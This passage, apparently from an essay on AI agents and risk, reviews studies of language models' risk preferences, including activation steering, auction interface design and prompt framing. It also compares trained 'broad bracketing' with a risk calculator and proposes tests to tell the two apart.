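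How a question is presented can also affect a model's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the choices together or explained their reasoning before answering. They attribute this to both changes making expected values easier to calculate. Easier calculation is a more likely cause than broad bracketing. Broad bracketing would also move a cautious model closer to risk-neutral, but the questions did not say that the outcomes would be added together.

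Researchers can also steer a model's attitude to risk by altering its internal activity. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) reports doing this with Gemma-2-9B. The model chose between pairs of gambles 3,000 times, and each time the researchers kept the gamble it chose and replaced the other. From these choices they estimated how much the model liked different gambles, then found a pattern in its internal activity that predicted those preferences. Adding the pattern while the model answered made it take more risks, and subtracting it made it more cautious. A pattern based on words associated with risk and safety had little effect.

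They tested steering on single gambles, so their results don't show whether it changes how the model groups choices. Making a model more willing to take risks in general is also a poor substitute for broad bracketing. One of their test questions offered an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars or a sure 3,000, and another offered the same amounts as losses. Compared with the sure option, the gamble is worth 200 dollars more on average in the first question and 200 less in the second. Steering towards risk therefore improves one choice and worsens the other, whereas a model that considers the total can take the first gamble and refuse the second.

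Changing the interface makes the better choice easier to see without changing the model. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Models bid too low when they submitted one sealed bid, but did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in.

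| Model | Average gap between bid and value, sealed bid (dollars) | Same gap with a rising price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

In this auction, splitting one decision into small steps helped because the right answer at each step depends only on the current price and the item's value. When risks add to a total, deciding on them one at a time could hurt, because the right choice on each depends on the others.

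Another of their changes was to lay out the payoffs in each possible case in the prompt, which is closer to showing a model the combined result of several bets. The models' errors fell by roughly half, both in auctions and in a task that matched students to schools. Prompts to plan through later rounds or think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall, so it may be better to show an agent the totals than to tell it to think ahead. These models were all fairly old, and Zhu, Shah and Parkes note that more capable models already play these games nearly perfectly.

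### A trained habit or a calculator

Instead of training a model to bracket broadly, a developer could give it a calculator that adds up a user's risks and shows the distribution of totals. No published study seems to have compared the two approaches. In Webb and Shu's experiments, people chose better when they saw the totals, while a vivid reminder of the number of plays had little effect. Models can do more of the arithmetic themselves than people can, but a calculator also lets the user see exactly which risks it includes and change the list.

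A calculator can also give false confidence if its inputs are wrong. For the hundred bets that each win 1,000 dollars or lose 750, it would give about a 7% chance of an overall loss if it assumed the bets were independent. If each pair of bets actually had a correlation of 0.1, the chance would be about 33%, assuming the total is roughly normally distributed. The agent or its user must therefore estimate how the risks are linked, and an agent that shares other copies' blind spots may underestimate the correlation.

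A trained habit is more useful when an agent meets a risk that nobody has listed, and it remains when a developer forgets to put an instruction in the prompt. But it is harder to inspect, and experiments by Dhoot and colleagues suggest that training a broad disposition can change behaviour the developer meant to leave alone. A developer could combine the two by training the agent to look for related risks and ask about the user's wishes, then having it use a calculator for the total. Software outside the model could still enforce any hard limit.

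To compare these approaches, an experimenter could test a model with and without the training, and with and without the calculator, on three kinds of choice:

| Choice | Right answer if judged alone | Right answer with the proper bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent, favourable bets for one cautious user | Refuse each | Accept them as a group |
| 200 actions that each slightly endanger a user's only two backups | Accept each | Refuse the full series |
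| The same favourable bets, each for a different cautious user | Refuse each | Refuse each |

A model that had only become more willing to take risks would pass the first test and fail the other two. A model that had learned to add up every risk it sees could pass the first two but fail the third, by treating different people's money as a single portfolio.
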